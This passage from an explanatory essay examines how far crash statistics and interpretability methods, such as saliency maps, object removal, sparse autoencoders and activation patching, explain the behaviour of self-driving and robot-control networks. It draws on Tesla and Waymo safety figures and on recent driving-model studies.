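| | Precision | Recall | F with β = 1 | F with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Detector B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 |

With β = 1, the engineers would pick B, which misses 24 hazards and raises 4 false alarms. With β = 2, they would pick A, which misses 10 hazards but raises 30 false alarms. They can make, defend and change this choice without interpreting either network.

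This gives engineers real control, but only over how the car behaves in general. An engineer who picked A can explain why the car brakes unnecessarily more often than it would with B, but not why it braked at one particular crosswalk. Ratti concedes that control is only partial, but for a different reason. The tools also influence what people aim for. Biologists who wanted to find mechanisms may settle for classification because that is what the networks are good at.

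Designers of autonomous vehicles also control less than popular discussions of ethics assume. They have to make every choice before the situation exists, without knowing whether the car will recognise it correctly. The Moral Machine, an online survey from the MIT Media Lab, collected over 40 million answers about whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid hitting someone. Dilemmas like these suggest that an engineer chooses the victim in a known situation.

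Much of what then happens lies outside anyone's design. A computer chip may slow down when it gets hot, so a car can recognise the same scene less well on a hot day. A pedestrian may jump to the side that the car has just chosen for its swerve. Even the paint could matter, if pedestrians notice a grey car later than a yellow one. But designers can influence how often something happens much more easily than they can decide what happens in one case. For example, they can increase the penalty for passing close to pedestrians and measure whether the car leaves more room over thousands of runs.

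### Checking the output instead of the reasoning

People already depend on calculations they can't follow. Crooked Timber (2026) gives the example of Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result from many random trials. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice.

Opaque networks can even help mathematicians discover theorems. Mathematicians studying knots trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties. The network's accuracy of about 0.78 suggested that the properties were connected. The mathematicians measured which inputs mattered most and used them to formulate a conjecture. They then found counterexamples, corrected the conjecture and proved it. People can accept the theorem without trusting the network, because the proof doesn't rely on it. The general claim is that opacity does no harm when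 people use a network only as a source of ideas and justify those ideas independently.

A self-driving car's output is an action, so the car has already braked or failed to brake by the time anyone has checked it independently. The closest equivalent to the proof is software that checks each trajectory before the car follows it, like Waymo's onboard safety layer. This check is fast but not fully independent. If it uses the same cameras as the planner, glare could blind both. It also can't catch a hazard that it has no way of detecting. Simulation and track tests before release are slower and more thorough, but they only cover situations that somebody thought to include. The crash record covers whatever the fleet actually meets, but it comes too late to help the people in those crashes.

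The knot example gives limited support to the view that reliability is enough for driving. The philosophical argument behind it makes an exception for high-stakes decisions based on the network's output itself, such as those made in driving.

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, proposes restricting where an opaque machine can act. An industrial robot's "envelope" is the space it can reach. Robbins extends the idea to five things people should know about any AI system: its training data, its inputs, its function, its possible outputs and the boundaries it works within. A program that classifies photographs of moles can stay opaque because people know all five. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is safe in any position because it can output only legal moves.

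Driverless cars fail this test badly because almost anything can happen on a road and the wrong output can kill. According to Robbins, a true envelope would need roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers, and signs that transmit signals to the cars. If that is too costly or implausible, Robbins thinks it would be unethical to use the cars at all.

Companies have since built something in between. Tesla's robotaxis keep to areas the company has marked out in advance and stay off motorways, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. The company therefore knows where the cars will drive, but not everything they will encounter there. The Zoox car that drove into smoke at a fire scene, for example, met something unexpected on an ordinary street.

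Robbins's conclusion looks too strong if a car without a full envelope injures far fewer people than human drivers do. But a company can't know at the start whether its car will be that safe. Waymo's cars drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, according to IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers. As the next calculation shows, 74,000 miles without an injury would have been almost no evidence of safety, so the driverless record can't have justified those early miles. Limits on where, when and how fast the cars drove would have mattered much more at that stage.

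### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without injuring anyone. Its true injury rate could still be above zero, because the fleet may have been lucky. If injuries happen independently and at a constant rate, then

chance of no injuries = e^(−rate × *n*)

The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is where rate × *n* = 3:

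upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 74,000 miles, this gives about 41 injury crashes per million miles, so the clean record would rule out only very dangerous driving.

In October 2026 Tesla published a safety report on its driverless robotaxis, covering 22 January to 18 October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) lists the mileage in each city, totalling 3,112,541 miles. Tesla counted no injuries. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound is therefore 3 ÷ 3.11, or about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. In late July, when Tesla had reported only 380,000 driverless miles, the bound with no injuries would have been 7.9.

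Tesla also estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. With those estimates, the formula gives the chance that drivers no better than humans would have had a clean record too:

| Type of collision | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone injured | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Airbag deployed | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | 0.52 | 59% |

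If Tesla's estimates are fair, luck alone is a very poor explanation for the absence of injuries. But the record provides almost no evidence about the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. Drivers as dangerous as humans would have hit none of them 59% of the time, and the data is compatible with a rate almost six times the human one.

The estimates may not be fair. According to Tesla Mag, Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla excluded a case in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and someone went to hospital. Excluding it is reasonable for judging the software, but then the human figure should also leave out crashes in which another vehicle hit the driver's car. If the hospital case were the only injury counted, the upper bound would rise to about 1.5 per million. Webtekno found a median speed of about 1.6 kilometres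 an hour in 43 crash reports about Tesla's robotaxis. Collisions at walking pace or below seldom injure anyone, so the record provides little evidence of how the cars would do on a motorway.

Waymo has a far larger record, which includes crashes. DSHR's Blog (2026) reports that Waymo's cars have driven 220 million miles without a human driver, with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo gives its rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths as 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. At the human rate, 220 million miles would produce about 46 such crashes, and a 94% reduction would leave about 3. The 95% upper bound for three crashes is 7.75 ÷ 220 million miles, or about 0.035 per million miles, which is a sixth of the human rate.

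These figures can't be compared directly with Tesla's 0.96, which covers injuries of any severity. As a rough comparison, a fleet with no serious injuries would need about 14 million miles (3 ÷ 0.21) to show that it beats Waymo's human benchmark. Tesla's 3.1 million miles fall short of that, as would the 10 million autonomous miles it announced on 2 December 2026. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, adds that it was unclear whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor.

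Waymo reported in March 2026 that its cars had been in 544 fewer crashes causing injuries of any severity than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies that its cars had about 120 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 660. With 120 crashes, chance alone makes the rate uncertain by only about a fifth either way. Unlike Tesla's injury count, these figures include crashes no matter who was at fault.

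With a sample this large, the human benchmark is a bigger worry than luck. It ranges from 0.10 serious-injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco, so the same driving could look excellent in one city and ordinary in another. Crash statistics also miss some human crashes. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. A benchmark that ignores these crashes would make humans look safer than they are, while one that overcorrects would make robotaxis look too safe by comparison. The mileage figures come from the companies because, as IIHS notes, the US has no national requirement to report them.

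David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. He may still be right about crashes overall, including scrapes that people don't report. But Waymo's rate of serious injuries is far enough below the benchmark for human drivers in the cities where it operates that only a very large error in the benchmark would cancel the difference.

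### One decision, and the next version

An average over millions of miles can hide big differences between situations. In an earlier release, Waymo compared its crashes with the human benchmark by type. At intersections, its cars had 8 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 198. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 44 compared with 76. Someone deciding whether to trust the car at an intersection therefore needs a different number from someone driving close behind it.

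Even a breakdown like this can't explain an individual decision. Two fleets could have identical injury rates even if one sometimes misses cyclists in the dark and the other sometimes misses children who step out between parked cars. An injured cyclist couldn't learn from either rate whether the car had detected them. Crash totals also leave out bad driving that happens to hurt nobody. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceeded speed limits near schools, in incidents without a collision or an injury.

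The formula also assumes a constant rate, which a software update can change overnight. Tesla describes its next major version, v15, as a new architecture with roughly ten times as many parameters, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). If none of the earlier evidence applied to a new version, the mile count would restart at zero. Waymo drives about 380,000 miles a day, according to figures in DSHR's Blog. At that pace, a completely new version would need about 38 days without a serious injury to show that it beats the human benchmark, and about 19 months to drive as many miles as Waymo's present record covers.

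Some of the evidence about the old version still applies after a small update. But the size of a change to the weights does not reliably predict its effect, and even a small change can greatly alter behavior in a rare situation. To judge how much of the evidence still applies, engineers need at least some idea of which things in a scene the old version responded to and whether the new version responds to them in the same way.

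## Which objects in view change the car's path?

To find out which things in a scene a driving network responds to, researchers often start with a saliency map, a heat map laid over the camera image. In the basic version, the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the output most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it through the gradient:

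saliency of an input = change in output ÷ small change in that input

In the toy braking network from earlier, the cyclist is at nearness 0.8 and moving at 1 metre per second. Raising the nearness by 0.01 adds 0.006 to the braking, and raising the speed by 0.01 adds 0.009, so the saliencies are 0.6 and 0.9. If the brakes have a maximum of 0.4, the network's sum of 0.48 already exceeds it, so a small change in either input has no effect and both saliencies are zero. But removing the cyclist would still reduce the braking from 0.4 to 0. Saliency measures the effect of a small change, which can be very different from the effect of removing the object.

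### Where the network is sensitive

A heat map also doesn't show how the network identified the object. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an image classifier whose map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as its map for a transverse flute. Similarly, a bright patch over a cyclist could mean the network detected a cyclist, a pedestrian or just an edge.

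Some maps hardly depend on the network. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned. One popular method, Guided Backpropagation, still produced nearly the same maps, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Plain gradient maps and those from another method, Grad-CAM, did change, as they should.

A map that passes that test can still be a poor guide to behaviour. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves, for a broad class of scoring methods, that two models can behave in opposite ways near an input and still receive the same score. One model could brake harder as a cyclist gets nearer while the other brakes less. In an online study by Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps helped participants notice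 some features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images.

*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experimental check of such maps in driving. The maps, made for NVIDIA's steering network, highlighted lane lines, the bottoms of cars and the grass at the road's edge. When the team shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture. Shifting everything else had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the highlighted regions together controlled the steering, but it doesn't show how much each region contributed.

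In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) mapped their steering network's attention weights, then blanked out the highlighted patches one at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. They found that 62% of the patches in one dataset and 58% in another were spurious, meaning that removing them did not make the prediction worse.

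Attention does no better in a more recent planner. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, used a planner that takes a list of objects instead of camera images, so they could delete an object without editing a picture. They ran more than 80,000 simulated scenes. First they measured how much the plan changed when they only reordered the list, which should make no difference. They then counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. Reordering exceeded these limits 1% of the time.

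On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified that object 98.3% of the time. On larger roads and at intersections, when two objects were relevant, it identified slightly under half of them. It also flagged many irrelevant objects. In one scene, attention highlighted the car directly ahead, which was leaving the intersection, and missed the car crossing the planner's path.

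### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also predict a driver's actions very well from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its training images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second, the light is on in almost all 30 braking frames. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore predicts the braking in the recordings almost perfectly. The rule fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake.

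The underlying problem is a common cause. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), the hazard on the road both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. If training doesn't distinguish these two effects, the network may treat one as the cause of the other.

The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues point to similar results from an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A network that also received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one without them. But when the two networks drove, the one given past positions covered little more than half the distance the other did and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely. An open-loop test on recordings would therefore have favoured the network that drove worse.

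As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs, then trying out the resulting drivers or asking an expert about the situations where the drivers disagree. A driver that ignores the brake light will do better on the road even if it does slightly worse on the recordings.

Covering the brake light in a recording would show that the network depends on it, but only someone who knows how brake lights work could tell that this dependence is a mistake. Removing an object from a scene likewise tests whether the network responds to that object, not whether it should.

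### Painting out one object at a time

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) looked for the cause of a stop by removing objects from video. They trained a network to predict "go" or "stop", masked one car or pedestrian at a time, and picked the object whose removal most raised the score for "go". That object matched the annotated cause in 93% of test frames where the driver had stopped for congestion, but in only 36% of those where the driver had stopped for a crossing pedestrian. The annotations describe what stopped the human driver, so in some of the mismatches the network may have relied on something else.

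In July 2026, Panda, Maia and colleagues applied the idea to NVIDIA's vision-language-action model Alpamayo 1 (formerly Alpamayo-R1) in *What Do They See?*. They took the frame with the most detected objects from each of a set of street scenes in Boston and Singapore, which gave them 210 images with 6 to 32 objects each. One program detected the objects, a second traced their outlines, and an image generator replaced each object in turn with plausible background. This produced 3,062 pairs of images, each pair differing by one object.

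The team ran the model on both images of each pair. Because Alpamayo 1's trajectories vary from run to run, they sampled several per image and averaged them point by point. They measured the average displacement between the two mean trajectories. If painting out a cyclist moved three successive points by 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0 metres, the average displacement would be (0.1 + 0.4 + 1.0) ÷ 3 = 0.5 metres. This calculation does not use the human driver's path.

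Averaging the trajectories can hide a response. Suppose half of the samples pass an obstacle two metres to the left and half pass it two metres to the right. Their mean runs straight through the obstacle. If the model drives straight once the obstacle is gone, the average displacement is zero, even though every trajectory changed.

| Object removed | Number | Mean shift (metres) | How often it ranked first in its scene |
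|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 19.1% |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 16.4% |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 7.7% |
| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 7.9% |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 3.6% |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 5.0% |

(The paper's text still has the letters X and Y where the figures for buses should be, but its tables are complete.)

Traffic lights rank high for such small objects, and their colour seems to matter. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 for a green one. This would make sense if removing a red light lets a stopped car go, while a car at a green light is going anyway. But the classifier could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, so the comparison leaves out more than three quarters of them.

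More strangely, the 17 fire hydrants had a higher mean influence than the traffic lights. In one scene the most influential object was labeled a tennis racket, but the label came from automatic detection and may have been wrong. Panda and colleagues also describe a case in which a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's path.

### How much of the ranking is noise?

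Panda and colleagues ran the whole test three times with different random seeds, which set the random starting values. Only 14.6% of the top-three objects kept their exact rank, and 39.7% stayed in the top three. With about 15 objects in a scene, chance would put a given object in the top three of another run about a fifth of the time. The rankings therefore agree more often than chance would predict, but they are far too unstable to be used to identify the one object that mattered in a scene.

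Panda and colleagues don't report how far the mean trajectory moves when the unedited image is run again with new random numbers, which would be a useful control. Distances can't be negative, so random variation doesn't cancel out of the scores, and some of the 0.229 metres for a green light could be the model's ordinary variation. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's limit of 1.5 metres is for a different planner and doesn't necessarily apply to this one, but at least three quarters of the objects in every class that Panda and colleagues list fall below it.

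The lack of a baseline affects two of the paper's main findings. In 148 of the 210 scenes, the top object's shift was more than two standard deviations above the scene's mean, which Panda and colleagues take as a sign that some object has disproportionate influence. The median was 2.35. But some object must have the largest shift in every scene. Among 15 random numbers drawn from an exponential distribution, where small values are common and large ones rare, the largest is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The paper also attributes the most extreme scores to sparse scenes. That can't be right, because with only six objects the score can't exceed about 2.2, no matter how dominant one object is.

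Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues see this as evidence that the model doesn't simply track the most safety-critical object, but chance would produce about the same rate. A few cases are harder to attribute to chance, such as a scene in which removing either of two cars brought the best trajectory closer by about two metres or more.

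The test conditions were also unusual for this model. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the model's documentation, specifies four cameras with four frames each and says the model was tested only in that setting. Panda and colleagues blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image. A still image shows where a pedestrian is but gives only hints, such as posture, about which way they are walking. That might explain why someone who had already crossed could rank above someone stepping out.

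Object size also complicates the ranking. The top-ranked objects covered 38,706 pixels on average and the second-ranked ones 13,932. Large objects in the image are often close to the car, so their high rank may be correct. But painting out a bus also replaces far more of the image than painting out a traffic light, and the model may be responding partly to the newly generated background. Painting a patch of the same size onto empty road or a blank wall would help separate the two effects.

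Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects more carefully in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, which tested the model's written reasoning. They erased each object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every frame of every camera that showed it. They rejected edits that left traces, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights on the road. They used the same random seed for the original and edited versions. In a separate test, blanking all the cameras moved Alpamayo 1's path by 3.24 metres on average. Removing a bus in Panda and colleagues' test had about a fifth of that effect, though the comparison is rough because the footage was different.

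### Following a removed object through the layers

Panda and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of the two images, layer by layer, using

difference = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, so a difference of 0 means that removing the object left the pattern unchanged.

The vision encoder, the first part of Alpamayo 1, showed differences of around −0.0000001. Values this tiny look like rounding error, and this difference can't be negative because cosine similarity can't exceed 1. Panda and colleagues instead interpret the negative sign as meaning that the edited region is more self-consistent. Taken literally, the values would mean that the encoder's numbers stayed the same in the patches where an object had disappeared, so a fault in the measurement seems more likely.

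In the language model, which comes next, the differences stayed flat for about 15 layers and then separated by type of object. By the last layer, removing a bus produced a difference of about 0.06 and removing a truck about 0.02, while cars and bicycles stayed near zero. Removing a bus also changed the representation of the surrounding scene. When the team converted the internal numbers into word probabilities, removing an object changed the probability of its name by only about 0.00001, and removing a bus raised the probability of "bus". Panda and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent objects as categories with names. The model might instead store the category in a form this method can't read.

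Removing an object made a median difference of only 0.0002 at the last token before the trajectory component. The trajectory component then amplified these differences by a median of 47 to 106 times, depending on the type of object, and by more than 1,000 times in some scenes. About 17% of removals were "silent", meaning they had a below-median effect on that token but an above-median effect on how close the best trajectory came to the human trajectory.

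The amplification may be partly an artefact, because dividing by a number close to zero gives a huge ratio. The trajectory component also reads the stored numbers for every other token, so removing an object can affect the path through those tokens rather than the last one. Panda and colleagues accept that silent removals must affect the path by some such route, and say that existing tools can't trace it.

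### What a ranking could prove about one braking decision

Suppose a car braked beside a cyclist, and an engineer has the full recording from every camera. The engineer edits the cyclist and their shadow out of every frame, then runs the software many times on both versions. If the car brakes in nearly every run with the cyclist and in almost none without, and painting over patches of the same size elsewhere makes no difference, the braking depended on something in that part of the picture. This test gives much stronger evidence about that one decision than a bright patch on a heat map does.

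If a car brakes for a cyclist, that doesn't establish that its network recognised a cyclist. An engineer could test this by replacing the cyclist with a rubbish bin of the same size. If the car brakes just as hard, it was probably responding to the cyclist only as an obstacle.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops behind another car at a red light. If an engineer removes only the car ahead or only the light, the self-driving car still stops, so each object would score zero even though either was enough to stop it. The engineer has to remove both at once to discover this. With 15 objects there are 105 possible pairs and 455 groups of three, so testing every combination quickly takes a lot of computation.

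An object's rank doesn't show how far its removal shifted the car's path, which could be three metres or ten centimetres for the top-ranked object. Average displacement doesn't show whether the car braked, swerved or sped up. The ranking also includes only the objects that somebody removed. If the car braked for a shadow further on that nobody removed, the ranking would omit the shadow and might put the cyclist first for a shift that was mostly noise.

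## What have researchers found inside driving and robot networks?

Editing a cyclist out of a recording can show that a car braked because of something in that part of the picture, but not whether its network recognised a cyclist. To find out, researchers have to study the network's internal representations, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They developed most of its methods on language models and have only recently applied them to driving and robot networks.

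### Why one number can stand for several things

The obvious approach is to take one neuron at a time and look for what makes it respond. This often fails, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which means that a network encodes more features than it has numbers to hold them. (A feature here is a direction in the internal representation that responds to some pattern in the input.)

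Suppose a network must represent four things with two internal numbers, *u* and *v*. A cyclist adds 1 to *u* and a toll booth subtracts 1. A red light adds 1 to *v* and a tractor subtracts 1. A cyclist at a red light then gives (1, 1), and a tractor at a toll booth gives (−1, −1). But a cyclist at a toll booth leaves *u* at 0, the same as if neither were present. So superposition is only practical when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

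Someone who examined *u* alone would find a number that responds to both cyclists and toll booths, and might conclude that it makes no sense. Real networks are even harder to interpret, because each feature usually spreads across many numbers.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal representation as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained such autoencoders on a language model, gives the standard equations:

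*f* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the original list of internal numbers, *f* is the list of feature activations, and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x* from the features. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise

(distance between *x* and *x̂*)² + λ × (sum of the entries in *f*)

The second term penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Many newer autoencoders drop this penalty and instead keep the largest few entries of *f* and set the rest to zero.

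For the toy network, four features and no biases are enough:

cyclist = max(0, *u*), toll booth = max(0, −*u*)

red light = max(0, *v*), tractor = max(0, −*v*)

The internal representation (0.9, −0.4) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0.4), which indicates a fairly clear cyclist and a faint tractor. Rebuilding gives *u* = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 and *v* = 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, which are the original values.

Researchers name a network's features after training, often by looking at the images that activate a feature most strongly. A name chosen this way is a guess, so Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders*, treat the features as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments.

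### What a probe, a push and a transplant can prove

*Probing* means training a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to predict something from the network's internal numbers. In the earlier example with cyclists and wet roads, a probe trained on labelled scenes would learn the formula *c* = (*p* + *q*) ÷ 2. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Probes can find only what researchers thought to look for, and *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that probes alone provide no reusable set of features for comparing different robot models.

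*Steering* means changing a feature's value while the network runs. If raising a feature increases the planned braking, the feature can influence braking. It may still have little effect in ordinary driving, for instance if researchers raised it to a value it never reaches on the road.

*Activation patching* copies a network's internal numbers from one run into another. Researchers might run a planner on a scene with a green light, run it again with the light changed to red, and repeat the green run with one layer's numbers taken from the red run. If the planner stops the car, those numbers contain information that distinguishes red from green. This locates the information but doesn't show how the network encodes it.

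Exact patching needs a separate run for every layer and position, so researchers often use a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (value in one run − value in the other) × change in output per unit change in the value

The estimate assumes that the output changes in a straight line, so it can be very inaccurate when the output doesn't. In the toy braking network, the sum inside neuron *b* is 0.2 when the cyclist is moving and −1.8 when the cyclist is standing still. Copying the 0.2 into the standing-still run adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the braking. But the neuron is off in that run, so a tiny change to its sum has no effect, and the estimate multiplies the 2.0 difference between the sums by 0, which gives 0.

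Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked the estimate against exact patching on two models that control robots. The two methods agreed closely for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but hardly at all for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, where the correlation was 0.089. A map of the important layers in π0.5 based only on the estimate could therefore be badly misleading.

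### Route, speed and braking in a small planner

Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the query, the list of 384 numbers through which all camera information in their planner has to pass. The autoencoder keeps 24 of its 384 features active per scene. Because it has only as many features as the query has numbers, it can represent the query more sparsely but can't separate it into a larger number of features. If superposition is severe in this planner, meaning the query encodes many more features than it has numbers, some of the autoencoder's features probably still mix several things.

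The team ran the autoencoder on 106,360 scenes and excluded 126 features that were active in very few scenes or in more than half of them. They then grouped features that tended to be active together, and most of the remaining features fell into four groups. The team assigned each scene to the group with the highest average activity. Two groups matched routes that go straight on, one matched left turns and one matched right turns. A scene's group matched its route in 98.3% of scenes, although the team had not used the route to form the groups.

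The route is one of the planner's inputs, so this result only shows that the information survives four rounds of attention in a form the autoencoder can separate, not that the network worked out where to go from the road ahead. The many scenes where the car goes straight also raise the overall accuracy of 98.3%. Accuracy was 99.8% for those scenes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns. For these to average 98.3%, roughly 78% to 89% of the scenes must have been straight, so a program that always answered "straight" would have been right that often. The two straight groups separated slow driving from fast driving, which is a nice result for a method that uses no labels, but the planner also receives the car's speed as an input.

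How much do the features depend on the camera at all? Gagvani and colleagues took 9,000 images and ran each one with all three routes and with two histories, one of a stationary car and one of a car moving steadily. They then divided up the variation in the features:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
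| Image | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with route, past motion or both | 18.5% |

The combinations cover cases where one input changes the effect of another, such as when a red light affects the features more if the car is moving. About a third of the variation therefore involves the image. This share depends partly on the design of the test, which gave each route equal weight and had the car stationary in half of the runs. The route changes much less often on a normal drive, so the image might account for more of the variation there.

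The team next looked for features that respond to particular things in the picture. They used an image generator to turn 193 green lights red and to add 46 stop signs and 145 pedestrians, then recorded which features rose or fell. Separately, they raised individual features by hand and measured the change in braking. If a feature rises when the light turns red, raising it by hand should make the planner brake harder.

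The effect went in the expected direction in 61% of cases, while chance would give 50%. The correlation between the two measurements was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other (0.172² ≈ 0.03). Some of the edits were poor, which would weaken the correlation. One warped the scene and deleted parked cars, and another put the pedestrian on a pavement well away from the car's path. Even so, the results are only weak evidence that the planner has a feature for red lights that makes it brake.

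Some single features have a strong effect. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where the team tried it. Oddly, this feature belongs to the group most active during fast, straight driving. A researcher who named it from that group's images might well have called it "open road". Its link to braking may just be that a fast car has more speed to lose.

Gagvani and colleagues also tried to put the features to use. They added a small network that corrects the planner's scores for its 50 candidate trajectories, and compared three versions of it:

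| What the correcting network receives | Reduction in average displacement |
|---|---|
| Features from the sparse autoencoder | 3.44% |
| Output of an equally large encoder trained only for this task | 2.86% |
| The raw query | 2.74% |

The raw query, which nobody can read, provides 80% of the benefit. The planner starts from an average displacement of 1.40 metres, so the full gain is about 4.8 centimetres, and the autoencoder adds only about one centimetre of that over the raw query. The features seem to be a slightly more convenient form of the same information, so the gain isn't evidence that people understand them.

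### The car ahead, the traffic light and the unused camera

Motzkus and Bernhard examined two other research planners, GTRS and iPAD. GTRS gives every candidate trajectory separate scores for criteria such as progress, collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights, so researchers can study which features affect which score.

Researchers found features that responded to things people would recognise. One responded to yellow road markings at left turns. Several responded to a car ahead, and they differed according to the car's distance, type and colour. Two of these responded to the same car but at different moments, which suggests that the planner may distinguish earlier frames from later ones.

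Motzkus and Bernhard then replaced car-ahead features one at a time with their average values and measured how each score changed. As expected, the features affected the collision scores, much more strongly for candidate trajectories likely to hit the car. But they also affected the traffic-light score. The planner probably learned to treat a car close in front as evidence about the light, because such a car often means there is a junction. This is the same kind of mistake as braking because the dashboard brake light is on. The planner could make errors when no cars are waiting at a red light, or when traffic is queuing somewhere without one.

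It is unclear how much harm this does. GTRS scored 99.9% for obeying traffic lights on the test scenes, so it made too few errors there to show whether a bad correlation causes harm. A test with red lights on empty roads would be more informative.

When Motzkus and Bernhard removed the rear camera's image from iPAD's input, the features did not change, and they could measure no influence of that camera on the output. Presumably the planner could score well on its training data without the rear view. This test doesn't require knowing what any feature represents, and it would be worth running on any car that changes lanes.

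Finally, they tried a repair. They chose one feature that appeared to lower several scores and two others closely correlated with it, set all three to zero, and ran the planner again:

| Version of GTRS | Overall driving score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.524 |
| With the autoencoder inserted | 0.496 |
| With the autoencoder and three features suppressed | 0.593 |

Inserting the autoencoder hurts performance because the later layers receive an imperfect copy of the original numbers. Suppressing the three features more than made up for this loss. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, and the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became safer partly by covering less ground.

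This is an easy way to change a network without retraining it, but it's weaker evidence of understanding the network than it seems. Motzkus and Bernhard picked the three features for their influence on the scores and their correlation with each other, and don't say what any of them represents. They also don't report what happens after suppressing three random features. The choice of autoencoder alone shifts the score a lot. The score fell to 0.418 with 128 features and rose to 0.552 with one of the 1,024-feature versions, although both autoencoders' copies preserved at least 98% of the variation in the original numbers. The planner therefore scored higher with the larger autoencoder than without it, even when no features were suppressed.

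### Robot arms that encode an instruction and don't follow it

Robot arms are easier to experiment on than cars, because a failed attempt does little damage. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models and one model without language over more than 420,000 attempts at tasks, nearly all in simulation. They start from a puzzling failure, in which a model that puts a tin of soup in a basket on command drops it on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres.

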